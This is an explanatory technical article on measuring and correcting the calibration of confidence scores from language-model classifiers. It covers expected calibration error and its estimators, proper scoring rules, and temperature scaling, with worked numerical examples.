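# Confidence scores from BERT-style and GPT-style language models: temperature scaling and calibrated probabilities

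## What a confidence score is and how its calibration is measured

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that a model's output is correct. For example, a language model that sorts customer reviews might label one of them "negative" with a confidence of 0.79. The system's operator can then accept the confident labels and send the doubtful ones to a person. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the outputs are correct, so that 80% of outputs with confidence 0.8 are correct. Many neural networks are poorly calibrated straight after training. Temperature scaling, the best-known fix, adjusts the scores afterwards with a single number, without changing the model.

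*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces the standard calibration plot back to tables that meteorologists drew up around 1920. In machine learning, interest in calibration surged after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared two image classifiers on the same set of small photographs. The average confidence of LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. This surprised the researchers, because a 2005 study had found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-way choices. Researchers have since proposed about ten new measures of calibration a year. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) counts 82 major measures.

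### From a sentence to a probability

Two kinds of language model can label the sentence "The battery died after two days" as negative, neutral or positive, but they compute probabilities differently. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) classify BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) as an encoder-only model, suited to tasks like text classification, and GPT (Generative Pre-trained Transformer) as a decoder-only model, suited to generating text.

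An encoder processes the whole sentence at once and turns it into a list of numbers. To make a classifier out of it, engineers add a small final layer and train the result on labelled examples, a step that goes by the name of fine-tuning. The final layer outputs one raw score per label. These raw scores are logits. A logit can be any real number, so it is not yet a probability. The softmax function does the conversion: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total,

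$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of label $k$ and $K$ is the number of labels. With some invented logits for the battery review, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Label | Logit $z$ | $e^z$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.786 |
| neutral | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.175 |
| positive | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.039 |

The classifier outputs the label with the largest probability, here "negative", and the confidence is that probability, 0.79. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding 10 to all three would not change them. Increasing the differences would move the confidence towards 1. Temperature scaling works by increasing or decreasing these differences.

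A generative model receives a prompt, perhaps the review followed by "The sentiment is". It then computes a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, instead of only three logits. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens or more. Softmax converts the logits into a probability for each possible next token. The system picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text.

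Suppose the first step gives "negative" a probability of 0.52, "neutral" 0.08 and "positive" 0.05. The remaining 0.35 is spread over thousands of other tokens, including "bad", "clearly" and "Negative" with a capital letter. The confidence that the review is negative could be 0.52, or 0.52 / 0.65 = 0.80 if only the three permitted words count, or somewhat more than 0.52 if "bad" counts as the same answer. These definitions are equally reasonable, and an answer several tokens long allows more of them. Once one is chosen, the result is a number between 0 and 1 attached to an output that is right or wrong, so the tests for the encoder's 0.79 apply unchanged.

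### Perfect calibration

Softmax guarantees positive numbers that sum to one. It gives no guarantee that labels with a confidence of 0.79 are right 79% of the time. That is an extra condition, and Guo and colleagues write it as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. In shorter form: P(correct | confidence = p) = p. Among all the outputs that have confidence p, a fraction p is correct.

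The calibration condition applies to groups of outputs. A single output is either right or wrong, so, as Lane notes, its confidence can match the outcome exactly only at 0 or 1. A single label at 0.79, whether correct or not, is no evidence of how well calibrated the model is. Out of a thousand labels at 0.79, a well-calibrated model should get about 790 right.

A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless. Suppose 60% of reviews are negative, and a program outputs "negative, 0.6" for every review without processing the text. The program is perfectly calibrated because it is right 60% of the time at a confidence of 0.6, but it cannot tell one review from another. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) give a similar example in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, in which a model outputs 0.5 for every picture in a set that is half dogs and half cats. A model can also be accurate but badly calibrated,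 such as a classifier that is right 95% of the time but assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every prediction.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Nobody can check the condition directly on real data, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two outputs share exactly the same value. The usual way round this is to pool outputs with similar confidence. Guo and colleagues cut the interval from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins of equal width and compute two averages for the set $B_m$ of outputs that land in bin $m$:

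$$\text{acc}(B_m) = \frac{\text{number of correct outputs in the bin}}{|B_m|}, \qquad \text{conf}(B_m) = \frac{\text{sum of the confidences in the bin}}{|B_m|}$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of outputs in the bin, so the left-hand quantity is the share of them that are correct and the right-hand quantity is their mean confidence. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal indicates overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than mean confidence, and a point above it indicates underconfidence.

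Lane advises plotting each point in a reliability diagram at the mean confidence of its bin rather than at the bin's midpoint, because scores often cluster near one edge of the bin. The diagram also does not show how many outputs each bin holds, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy may come from only a few examples. Guo and colleagues print a histogram of the confidences above each diagram.

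Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the $n$ outputs:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Maximum calibration error takes the worst bin instead of the average, which suits applications where a single bad region of scores could do harm:

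$$\text{MCE} = \max_{m}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

In an example with 100 predictions split into two bins, 60 have a mean confidence of 0.95 and 51 of those are correct, so accuracy is 0.85 and the gap is 0.10. The other 40 have a mean confidence of 0.65 and 26 are correct, so accuracy is 0.65 and there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, which means the scores are off by six percentage points on average. The maximum calibration error is 0.10. The ECE does not show that all of the error is in the most confident predictions, which a user is least likely to double-check.

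### Negative log-likelihood, the Brier score and proper scoring rules

Two older measures need no bins. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i(y_i)$$

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the average squared distance between the probabilities and the truth, where $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest:

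$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

Lower values are better for both measures. If the battery review's true label is "negative", its NLL is −log 0.786 = 0.24 and its Brier score is 0.078. If the true label is "positive", they are 3.24 and 1.57. Papers define these measures differently, so their figures are comparable only when the formulas match. Guo and colleagues sum NLL over examples, while others average it. Lane also divides the multi-label versions of both measures by the number of labels, which makes them a third of the values here on a three-label task.

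NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. For the Brier score a few lines of algebra show it. Let the true chance that a prediction is correct be $q$, let the reported confidence be $p$, and score only whether the prediction was correct. The expected squared error is

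$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and this is smallest at $p = q$. Shading the number up or down can only hurt. The average absolute error, which looks like a harmless variant, lacks the property. With $q = 0.7$ its expected value is $0.7 - 0.4p$, which keeps falling until $p = 1$, so a model does best by exaggerating.

ECE is not strictly proper either. The program that outputs "negative, 0.6" for everything gets an ECE of 0, and so does a flawless classifier that always has a confidence of 1, but their squared errors are 0.24 and 0. Lane sets out a standard decomposition that explains the difference, in which a strictly proper score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability measures calibration and is zero when the scores match the observed frequencies. Resolution measures how far the average outcome in each score group differs from the overall average,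 and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the data. On a task with two equally common classes, a model that always outputs 0.5 has reliability 0, resolution 0 and uncertainty 0.25, so it scores 0.25. A model that outputs 0.8 for half the cases and 0.2 for the other half, and is calibrated at both values, has resolution 0.09 and scores 0.16, although both models have an ECE of 0.

However, a proper score also reflects aspects of prediction quality other than calibration. Replacing each score in the 100 predictions above with its bin's mean gives a squared error of 0.1735. Changing the overconfident 0.95 to 0.85 then corrects the calibration completely, but lowers the squared error only to 0.1675. Nearly all of the remaining error arises because the scores don't separate correct from incorrect predictions within each bin, and no adjustment of the scores will fix that. A Brier score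 alone therefore gives very little information about calibration, but if it falls after an adjustment that leaves the chosen labels unchanged, that is good evidence that the confidence scores improved.

NLL penalizes confident mistakes without limit, and a single probability of zero on the right answer makes the whole average infinite. This is defensible in principle, because possible events should not get zero probability, but it means a few wrongly labelled test examples can dominate the result. The Brier score is bounded, so such examples affect it less.

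Classifiers can be miscalibrated even though most are trained to minimise NLL. Guo and colleagues tracked a ResNet during training and found that its test NLL got worse in the later stages while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. They suggest this happens because a network that already classifies almost all of its training examples correctly can lower its training NLL further only by raising its confidence. They don't claim to have proved this, but it fits their finding that larger networks had larger ECEs.

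### Where ECE goes wrong

The main problem with bins is that overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel when they fall in the same bin. In the example of 100 predictions, if 32 of the forty less confident predictions were correct instead of 26, their bin would be underconfident, with accuracy 0.80 against a confidence of 0.65. The sixty confident predictions, with 51 correct, would still be overconfident by 0.10, so the ECE would be 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. Merging the two bins would reduce the ECE to 0, because overall accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.83.

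The same thing can happen inside any bin, however narrow. Kumar and colleagues prove that for any choice of bins there is a data set on which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. That case is constructed, but they found a milder one in practice. They recalibrated an image classifier with Platt scaling, a close relative of temperature scaling, and measured its root-mean-square calibration error on 25,000 images. With 15 bins the measured error was about 0.02, but with finer bins they found that the error was at least twice that.

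Using many bins creates the opposite problem when the test set is small, because ECE is then substantial even for a perfectly calibrated model. If such a model makes ten predictions at confidence 0.8 in one bin, eight correct would give a gap of zero, but chance will often produce six, seven or nine. ECE takes absolute values, so a shortfall in one bin doesn't offset a surplus in another. The average gap from chance alone is about 0.10 with ten predictions in the bin and about 0.01 with a thousand.

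Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They built an artificial model that was perfectly calibrated by construction, with scores distributed like those of a real image classifier, and drew samples of 200 predictions from it. With the usual 15 equal-width bins, the ECE was systematically well above zero. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. Recalibration methods aim to produce such models, so the bias makes them look less successful than they are. It also distorts comparisons between test sets of different sizes, because the same model tends to get a lower ECE on a larger set.

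Estimates of calibration error can be too low with too few bins and too high with too many, and the right number depends on the unknown shape of the miscalibration. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) ran four ready-made sentiment classifiers of the BERT family on Amazon product reviews. They compared binned estimates from samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews with a reference value from 50,000. (They used the squared version of ECE, and the reference is itself an estimate, though a much better one.) Using one bin for every twenty reviews gave estimates that stayed too high. Using ten fixed bins worked well for a model trained on tweets and for a multilingual one, but gave unreliable results for the two models trained on film reviews. A user could not have known beforehand which of these cases applied.

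A better estimator cannot fully remove this difficulty. Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem that, without assumptions about the data, every estimator of squared ECE is badly wrong for some distribution, by an amount that does not shrink as the sample grows. This is because accuracy could jump up and down between neighbouring confidence values too finely for any finite sample to reveal. Every published ECE relies on the assumption that real classifiers do not behave this way, which is probably true.

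ECE can also jump when the scores barely change. Suppose two kinds of input are equally common, the answer "yes" is always right for one and always wrong for the other, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 for both. Its ECE is 0. If the scores shift to 0.501 for the first kind and 0.499 for the second, "yes" is right every time at 0.501 and never at 0.499, so the exact ECE rises to 0.499. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) examines these jumps and reports that, on real image classifiers, the ordinary binned ECE stayed close to a smoothed version that cannot jump. The jumps seem to need data more contrived than most test sets.

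Standard ECE uses only the top label's probability. For the battery review, it would use the 0.79 on "negative" and ignore the 0.175 on "neutral", even if that number is badly wrong. Kumar and colleagues give a medical example in which a system puts 50% on a benign tumour, 10% on an aggressive cancer and 40% on a long list of other conditions. The decision to order a biopsy depends on the 10%, which top-label ECE leaves out. Class-wise ECE includes it by computing a separate ECE for each label's probability and averaging the results. The strictest definition of calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to be jointly correct, but binning whole lists doesn't work beyond a few labels because nearly all the bins stay empty.

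Class-wise measures reintroduce a problem of scale because they average absolute gaps. If a model gives a rare label a probability of 0.001 and the label is right 1% of the time, the score is too low by a factor of ten, but the gap is only 0.009. When there are many labels and most are improbable for any given input, these small gaps dominate the average and make the model look well calibrated.

### Better estimators and what to report

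The easiest improvement is to give each bin the same number of predictions instead of the same width. In the simulations of Roelofs and colleagues, these equal-mass bins had less bias than equal-width bins. But bins become very wide where scores are sparse, and errors in opposite directions within a bin can cancel.

Debiased estimators subtract from each bin's gap an estimate of the amount due to chance. Roelofs and colleagues also propose a "sweep" that chooses the number of bins from the data. It adds equal-mass bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next, on the theory that a dip is more likely to be noise than a real feature of the model. The sweep did better than the debiased estimator for miscalibrated models, but worse for perfectly calibrated ones. They also compared ways of choosing the best of three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers, using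 a curve fitted to the data as the reference. The sweep led to the same choice as the reference for seven classifiers, compared with three for the standard binned ECE.

Other proposals do away with bins. Błasiok and Nakkiran replace them with a weighted average in which nearby predictions count for more than distant ones, and their method sets the width of the neighbourhood automatically. The resulting smooth ECE changes continuously with the predictions, and it comes with a smoothed reliability diagram. For people who must use bins, *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) recommends adding the bin width to the binned ECE to allow for miscalibration the bins may hide. With 15 equal bins, that means adding 0.067, more than the entire ECE of the first worked example. This gives a sound guarantee, but it is too coarse for comparing two decent models.

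Chatterjee and Barber's own measure, rankECE, is simple enough to compute in a spreadsheet for any yes-or-no outcome. Sort the predictions by confidence, take each one's residual (1 or 0 for the outcome, minus the confidence), multiply the residuals of neighbours, and average:

$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_{(i)} - p_{(i)})(y_{(i+1)} - p_{(i+1)})$$

Neighbours in the sorted list have almost the same confidence, but the random variation in their outcomes is independent. Take two neighbours at 0.9 from a calibrated model, and multiply their differences between outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and confidence. Both are right with probability 0.81, which gives a product of 0.01. One is right and the other wrong with probability 0.18, which gives −0.09. Both are wrong with probability 0.01, which gives 0.81. The expected product is 0.0081 − 0.0162 + 0.0081 = 0, so the noise that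 inflates a binned ECE averages to zero. In expectation the measure never exceeds the true squared ECE, and it is only slightly lower unless accuracy fluctuates sharply with confidence. On the four sentiment classifiers it tracked the reference value much better than the binned estimates did.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds on the link between calibration and proper scores. In the worked example, correcting the scores lowered the squared error by 0.006, which is exactly the squared calibration error, 0.6 × 0.10². The paper's estimator generalises this by fitting a correction to the scores on one part of the data and measuring how much it lowers the loss on the rest. A poor correction lowers the loss less, so the estimate errs on the low side in expectation. The same procedure can also estimate the absolute gaps used in ordinary ECE, with a loss that changes from prediction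 to prediction.

To compare estimators, they needed cases where the true calibration error is known. They took real classifiers of tabular data, fitted a model of how often each score was right, and drew new labels from that model, so the fitted curve was the true one. For two-label tasks, most of the estimators that fit and measure on the same points were too high in 69 to 98% of the draws, compared with 13 to 34% for the variants of their own estimator. On absolute gaps, however, plain ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied with their default method. The estimators that fit and measure on the same points were also better at ranking the eight models on each data set. This is plausible, because a bias that affects all the candidates alike changes their order little. Many of these tabular classifiers were already nearly calibrated (the median true error was 0.012), so the numbers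 may not carry over to language models, whose errors can be much larger.

None of these estimators detects the base-rate program, because it has no calibration error. Detecting it requires a proper score alongside the calibration figure. Lane's review recommends also reporting the square root of the Brier score when samples are small, since it is an upper bound on the calibration error and varies little with sample size. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) plots calibration and sharpness (roughly, how much the scores distinguish between cases) in the same diagram, and reports that some recalibration methods are hard to tell apart on calibration curves alone.

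Researchers have not agreed on a successor to ECE, but the advice converges on a few practices: using equal-mass bins or an estimator without bins, stating the sample size, giving an interval from resampling the test set, and also reporting NLL or the Brier score. Practice lags behind this advice, and binned ECE was still the most popular measure in 2024, according to Błasiok and Nakkiran. The size of the test set is the first thing to check about a binned ECE figure, because on 300 examples a difference of 0.01 between two models can easily be due to chance.

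## How temperature scaling works

Temperature scaling divides all of a classifier's logits by one positive number, T, before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

At T = 1 nothing changes. A larger T shrinks the differences between the logits and lowers the confidence, and a smaller T does the reverse. The value of T comes from labelled data, in four steps:

1. Train the classifier, then freeze its weights.
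2. Run it on a calibration set (labelled examples kept out of training) and store the logits and the correct labels.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest NLL on those labels.
4. In use, divide the logits of every new input by this T before the softmax.

The network processes the calibration set only once, because step 3 works on the stored table of logits and labels. Guo and colleagues report that this step takes a fraction of a second. The calibration set can be the same validation set that engineers use to choose training settings, which saves labelled data. The training examples are unsuitable because a network that has almost memorised them gets nearly all of them right, so even extreme confidence looks justified on them.

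### What T does to a single prediction

If an input has logits (4, 1, 0) for three labels, the softmax gives the first label a probability of 0.94. With T = 2 the logits become (2, 0.5, 0), and the probability falls to 0.74.

| T | First label | Second label | Third label | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.736 | 0.164 | 0.100 | 0.75 |
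| 10 | 0.415 | 0.307 | 0.278 | 1.08 |

As T grows, the scaled logits all approach zero, so each label's probability approaches 1/3, or 1/K with K labels. As T approaches zero, the gaps between the scaled logits grow without limit, so the top label's probability approaches 1. Dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest, so the classifier chooses the same label at every temperature and its accuracy stays the same.

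With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. At T = 1, an input with logits (4, 0, 0) has a confidence of 0.96, and one with logits (3, 0, −10) has a confidence of 0.95. At T = 2, the order reverses, with confidences of 0.79 and 0.82. An operator who automatically accepts the most confident half of the predictions may therefore accept a different set after scaling.

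*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) points out that a higher T makes each prediction less certain but does not always make the average prediction more even. Suppose half of a set of reviews have a logit margin (the difference between the two logits) of 6 in favour of "negative", and the other half have a margin of 1 in favour of "positive". The mean probability of "negative" is 0.63 at T = 1 and 0.67 at T = 2, so anyone who averages the probabilities to estimate the share of negative reviews will get a higher estimate at T = 2.

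Some systems return probabilities but no logits. This is no obstacle, because the logarithm of a probability is the logit minus a constant that is the same for all the labels of that input, and the softmax ignores such constants. Dividing log-probabilities by T gives the same result as dividing logits. So does raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_{j} p_j^{1/T}}$$

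For the example above with T = 2, the square roots of the three probabilities are 0.968, 0.216 and 0.131, and dividing the first by their sum gives a scaled probability of 0.736. The calculation needs every label's probability, unless there are only two labels, in which case the top one is enough. If the computer has rounded a probability to zero, its logarithm is not finite. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) handles this by limiting the logarithms to a minimum of around −90.

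The last column of the table is the entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one label has all the probability, and log K (here 1.10) when all the labels are equally likely. Mattei and Loureiro give a short proof that it rises with T. Write β = 1/T for the inverse temperature. Then

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta(z)$$

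where $\mathrm{Var}_\beta(z)$ is the variance of the logits if labels are drawn with the scaled probabilities. A variance cannot be negative, so entropy never rises with β, which means it never falls as T rises. The result doesn't depend on choosing entropy as the measure. At a higher temperature the top label has a smaller share of the probability, the top two together have a smaller share, and so on down the list. In the example the top two labels hold 0.98 at T = 1 and 0.90 at T = 2. All this concerns one choice from a list, and it can fail for a text that a model writes token by token.

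There are many ways to flatten a distribution, and temperature scaling is the one that changes the original least, if the measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

If the original distribution p has a single most likely label and no zero probabilities, then among all distributions with a required entropy, the one with the smallest divergence from p is p at some temperature. For example, the T = 2 row of the table has entropy 0.75 and a divergence of 0.205 from the T = 1 row. The distribution (0.741, 0.130, 0.130) has the same entropy but a divergence of 0.221, because it makes the second and third labels equally likely, while the original favors the second. Mattei and Loureiro trace versions of this theorem back to at least 1978. The theorem is a good argument for temperature scaling when all one knows is that a model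 is too certain. But it takes the required entropy as given, and a single T fitted to a whole data set may produce the wrong entropy for many of the inputs.

### Fitting T

Suppose a calibration set consists of ten yes/no predictions, each with a logit margin of 3, and eight of them are correct. With two labels, the softmax reduces to $1/(1+e^{-m/T})$ for a margin m, so the confidence at T = 1 is 0.95. NLL is a proper scoring rule, so it is lowest when the confidence equals the fraction of correct predictions, 0.8. Solving $1/(1+e^{-3/T}) = 0.8$ gives $e^{3/T} = 4$, so T = 3/ln 4 = 2.16.

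| T | Confidence | Observed NLL | Expected NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.649 | 0.191 |
| 1.5 | 0.881 | 0.527 | 0.365 |
| 2.16 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.731 | 0.513 | 0.582 |

The expected NLL in the last column is the average loss if outcomes occurred with the model's probabilities. At T = 1 the expected loss is 0.19 but the observed loss is 0.65, so the model is much too confident. At T = 3 the expected loss is larger than the observed loss. The two are equal at T = 2.16, the fitted value.

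This is true in general, as Mattei and Loureiro show. For one example with correct label y, the loss as a function of β is

$$\ell(\beta) = \log\sum_{j} e^{\beta z_j} - \beta z_y$$

Its first and second derivatives are

$$\ell'(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_\beta[z] - z_y, \qquad \ell''(\beta) = \mathrm{Var}_\beta(z)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\beta[z]$ is the mean logit under the scaled probabilities. The second derivative is never negative, so the loss is convex in β, and so is its average over the calibration set. A convex curve has no false minima in which a search could get stuck. At the minimum the average slope is zero, which means that the mean logit of the correct labels equals the mean logit that the scaled probabilities predict. A line of algebra turns this equality of logits into the equality of observed and expected NLL. Statisticians call this kind of condition moment matching.

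Guo and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting from that equality of mean logits. They prove that the softmax of z/T is the only solution that maximizes entropy while satisfying it. The fitted probabilities are therefore as spread out across the classes as they can be while still agreeing with the calibration labels on this one average.

The loss has one minimum as a function of T, but it is not convex, because it levels off towards log K (for K classes) as T grows. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) reports that most existing software still searches over T with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, and that the choice of step size sometimes led to poorer results. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) also uses L-BFGS, but writes T as $e^\tau$ and searches over τ, which keeps T positive. Berta and colleagues instead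 use bisection on β = 1/T. Because the slope of the loss increases with β, the program can check the sign of the slope at the middle of an interval, keep the half that contains the minimum, and repeat this 30 times. On their benchmark, this was faster than the existing implementations and gave an equal or lower test loss.

The size of the calibration set usually matters more than the solver. With ten predictions at a margin of 3, one more mistake would raise the fitted T from 2.16 to 3.54, and one fewer would lower it to 1.37. With a thousand such predictions, a typical sampling error of 13 labels in either direction would move T only to 2.04 or 2.30. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) reports that the error in the fitted inverse temperature shrank as calibration sets grew from 128 to 8,192 examples, in simulations repeated 500 times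 per setting. A few hundred examples are often enough to fit a single parameter, but not if nearly all the predictions are correct.

Temperature scaling fails when the model makes no errors on the calibration set. Lowering T then always lowers the NLL, so the best T is zero, which gives the model's chosen label a probability of 1. That could be appropriate if the input fully determines the label and the model has learned the rule, but more often the set is too small. A model that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 100 examples, and scaling would then replace an accurate confidence of 0.99 with 1.

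Mattei and Loureiro mention two remedies. One is to require T ≥ 1, so that scaling can only lower the confidence. This is safe, but it leaves an underconfident model uncorrected. The other, from *Rethinking Early Stopping*, is to mix in a small share of the uniform distribution:

$$p_k = \frac{N}{N+1}\,p_k(T) + \frac{1}{N+1}\cdot\frac{1}{K}$$

where N is the size of the calibration set. With two labels and ten correct predictions out of ten, the confidence comes out at 10.5/11 = 0.95. With a thousand out of a thousand it is 0.9995. The ceiling on confidence thus rises with the amount of evidence, which seems the more sensible behaviour.

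A single mistake rules out T = 0, because the loss on that example grows without limit as T falls. The fit can also fail in the opposite direction, where the best T is infinite and every probability becomes 1/K. This happens when the correct labels' logits are on average no higher than the logits of all the labels, which in the yes/no example means five or fewer correct out of ten. *SupportCal* (2026) derives the corresponding condition for a related method that fits T without labels, using a base model's probabilities instead. In practice, an infinite T suggests that the logits carry no useful information about the labels, or that someone has mixed up the label order.

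### Errors that one temperature cannot repair

Ten more predictions each have a logit margin of 1, which gives a confidence of 0.73, and nine of them are correct. The model is overconfident on the first ten predictions (0.95 against an accuracy of 0.80) and underconfident on the second ten (0.73 against 0.90). With one bin for each group, the ECE is (0.15 + 0.17)/2 = 0.16.

Minimising NLL over all twenty predictions gives T of about 1.5. The confidences become 0.88 and 0.66, and the ECE is (0.08 + 0.24)/2, which is still 0.16. Scaling has halved the error in the first group and increased it in the second, but it has lowered the NLL from 0.53 to 0.50, as intended. The first group has more influence on the fit because each prediction's error is weighted by its margin, which is 3 in the first group and 1 in the second. At the fitted T, the weighted errors cancel, since 3 × 0.08 = 1 × 0.24.

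Separate temperatures would work here: 2.16 for the first group and 1/ln 9 = 0.46 for the second. A single temperature cannot, because it always gives the larger margin the higher confidence, while the accuracies run the other way. The same goes for any correction that keeps the two groups in their original order. (With ten predictions per group, this reversal could easily be chance, but the arithmetic would be the same with ten thousand.)

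The choice of T also depends on which average is matched. Mattei and Loureiro describe an alternative by Clarté and colleagues, called expectation consistency, that sets the mean confidence equal to the accuracy. On the first ten predictions in the example, it gives the same T of 2.16. On all twenty, the accuracy is 0.85 and the mean confidence is already 0.84, so T is 0.95. This makes the scores slightly more confident, whereas minimizing NLL made them less confident. The ECE is again 0.16.

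A single temperature can sometimes correct a model's probabilities exactly. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes. The inputs in each class follow a normal distribution, with opposite means and the same spread, and the model's logit is a weighted sum of the inputs. In one dimension, with means of 1 and −1 and a variance of 1, the true log-odds at a point x are 2x. A model that has learned a logit of 5x is overconfident, and dividing the logit by T = 2.5 corrects it at every x. More generally, they show that if the model does better than chance, rescaling its weights by some factor removes the calibration error completely without changing how well the model separates the classes.

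If the classes are not equally common, the correction needs an added constant as well as a temperature. If their spreads differ, *Structured Matrix Scaling* shows that the ideal correction contains the square of the logit, which no choice of T can supply. Real networks do not have to fit either model, but many come close to needing only a temperature. When Guo and colleagues gave each label its own multiplier, the fitted multipliers were nearly equal.

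### Why trained classifiers need the correction

Training usually minimises NLL, and fitting T minimises it again by adjusting a single number. With unlimited training data and a flexible enough model, this second step would improve nothing, because NLL is a proper scoring rule and a calibrated model minimises it.

The usual explanation is that the two fits use different examples. Suppose a network classifies all of its training examples correctly but only 80% of new ones, with the same logit margin on every example. If the margin grows from 1.39 to 3, the training NLL falls from 0.22 to 0.05, while the NLL on new examples rises from 0.50 to 0.65. Training therefore increases the margin, and the resulting harm can be detected only on held-out data. The ResNet whose test NLL worsened while its accuracy improved fits this account. Guo and colleagues report in their supplement that the best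 T for that network rose throughout training as the entropy of its predictions fell.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* makes the argument more precise by splitting the validation loss, which is the loss on held-out data, into two parts. Calibration error is the part that the best possible recalibration would remove. Refinement error is the part that would remain because the model doesn't separate the classes well enough. Berta and colleagues tracked both errors in an 18-layer ResNet trained on small photographs and found that the two reached their minima at different times. Engineers commonly stop training when the total validation loss is lowest, which is a compromise because neither error is at its minimum then.

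One proposal is to fit a temperature after every pass through the training data and keep the version of the model whose validation loss is lowest after scaling. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, this lowered a ResNet's final test NLL from 1.015 to 0.983 compared with the usual stopping rule, with temperature scaling applied in both cases. Accuracy hardly changed (73.2% against 73.0%). There was almost no gain on a simpler set of house-number photographs, and on tabular data the advantage became clear only for data sets of about 10,000 examples or more. The gains are modest, but they support the view that training can keep improving a classifier after its probabilities have started to deteriorate.

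In 2017 it looked as though modern design choices were to blame. Guo and colleagues varied one at a time, mostly on CIFAR-100:

- They changed the depth of a ResNet with a fixed width, and the width of one with 14 layers. ECE grew substantially in both directions, even where the classification error fell.
- They trained a six-layer network with and without batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises training by standardising the values inside the network. It slightly improved accuracy and made calibration worse, whatever the learning rate.
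- They varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in a 110-layer ResNet. Calibration kept improving as the penalty increased, well past the point where accuracy was best. Engineers at the time were using less and less weight decay.

Guo and colleagues did not claim that any of these choices caused the miscalibration. A large model's capacity to memorise cannot fully explain it, because Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that even logistic regression is overconfident with far more examples than parameters. They assume the data come from a logistic model, so the fitted model has the right form. Its weights still pick up accidental patterns in the sample along with the real one. These accidental patterns make the model's scores on new inputs more extreme but contain no information about the labels of those inputs, so the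 true probability is closer to one half than the model's.

The overconfidence is roughly proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. In Bai and colleagues' analysis, which lets both numbers grow together, the model is always overconfident. If the number of parameters stays fixed while the data grow, classical theory predicts that overconfidence and underconfidence are about equally likely. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and no penalty on the weights. Bai and colleagues note that a penalty generally reduces the error, in line with the weight-decay result. They also construct a model of a slightly different form that is underconfident over part of the range, so overconfidence is not universal. Lane lists another possible cause of overconfidence, the piecewise-linear functions inside most modern networks, which can produce very confident predictions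 on inputs far from the training data.

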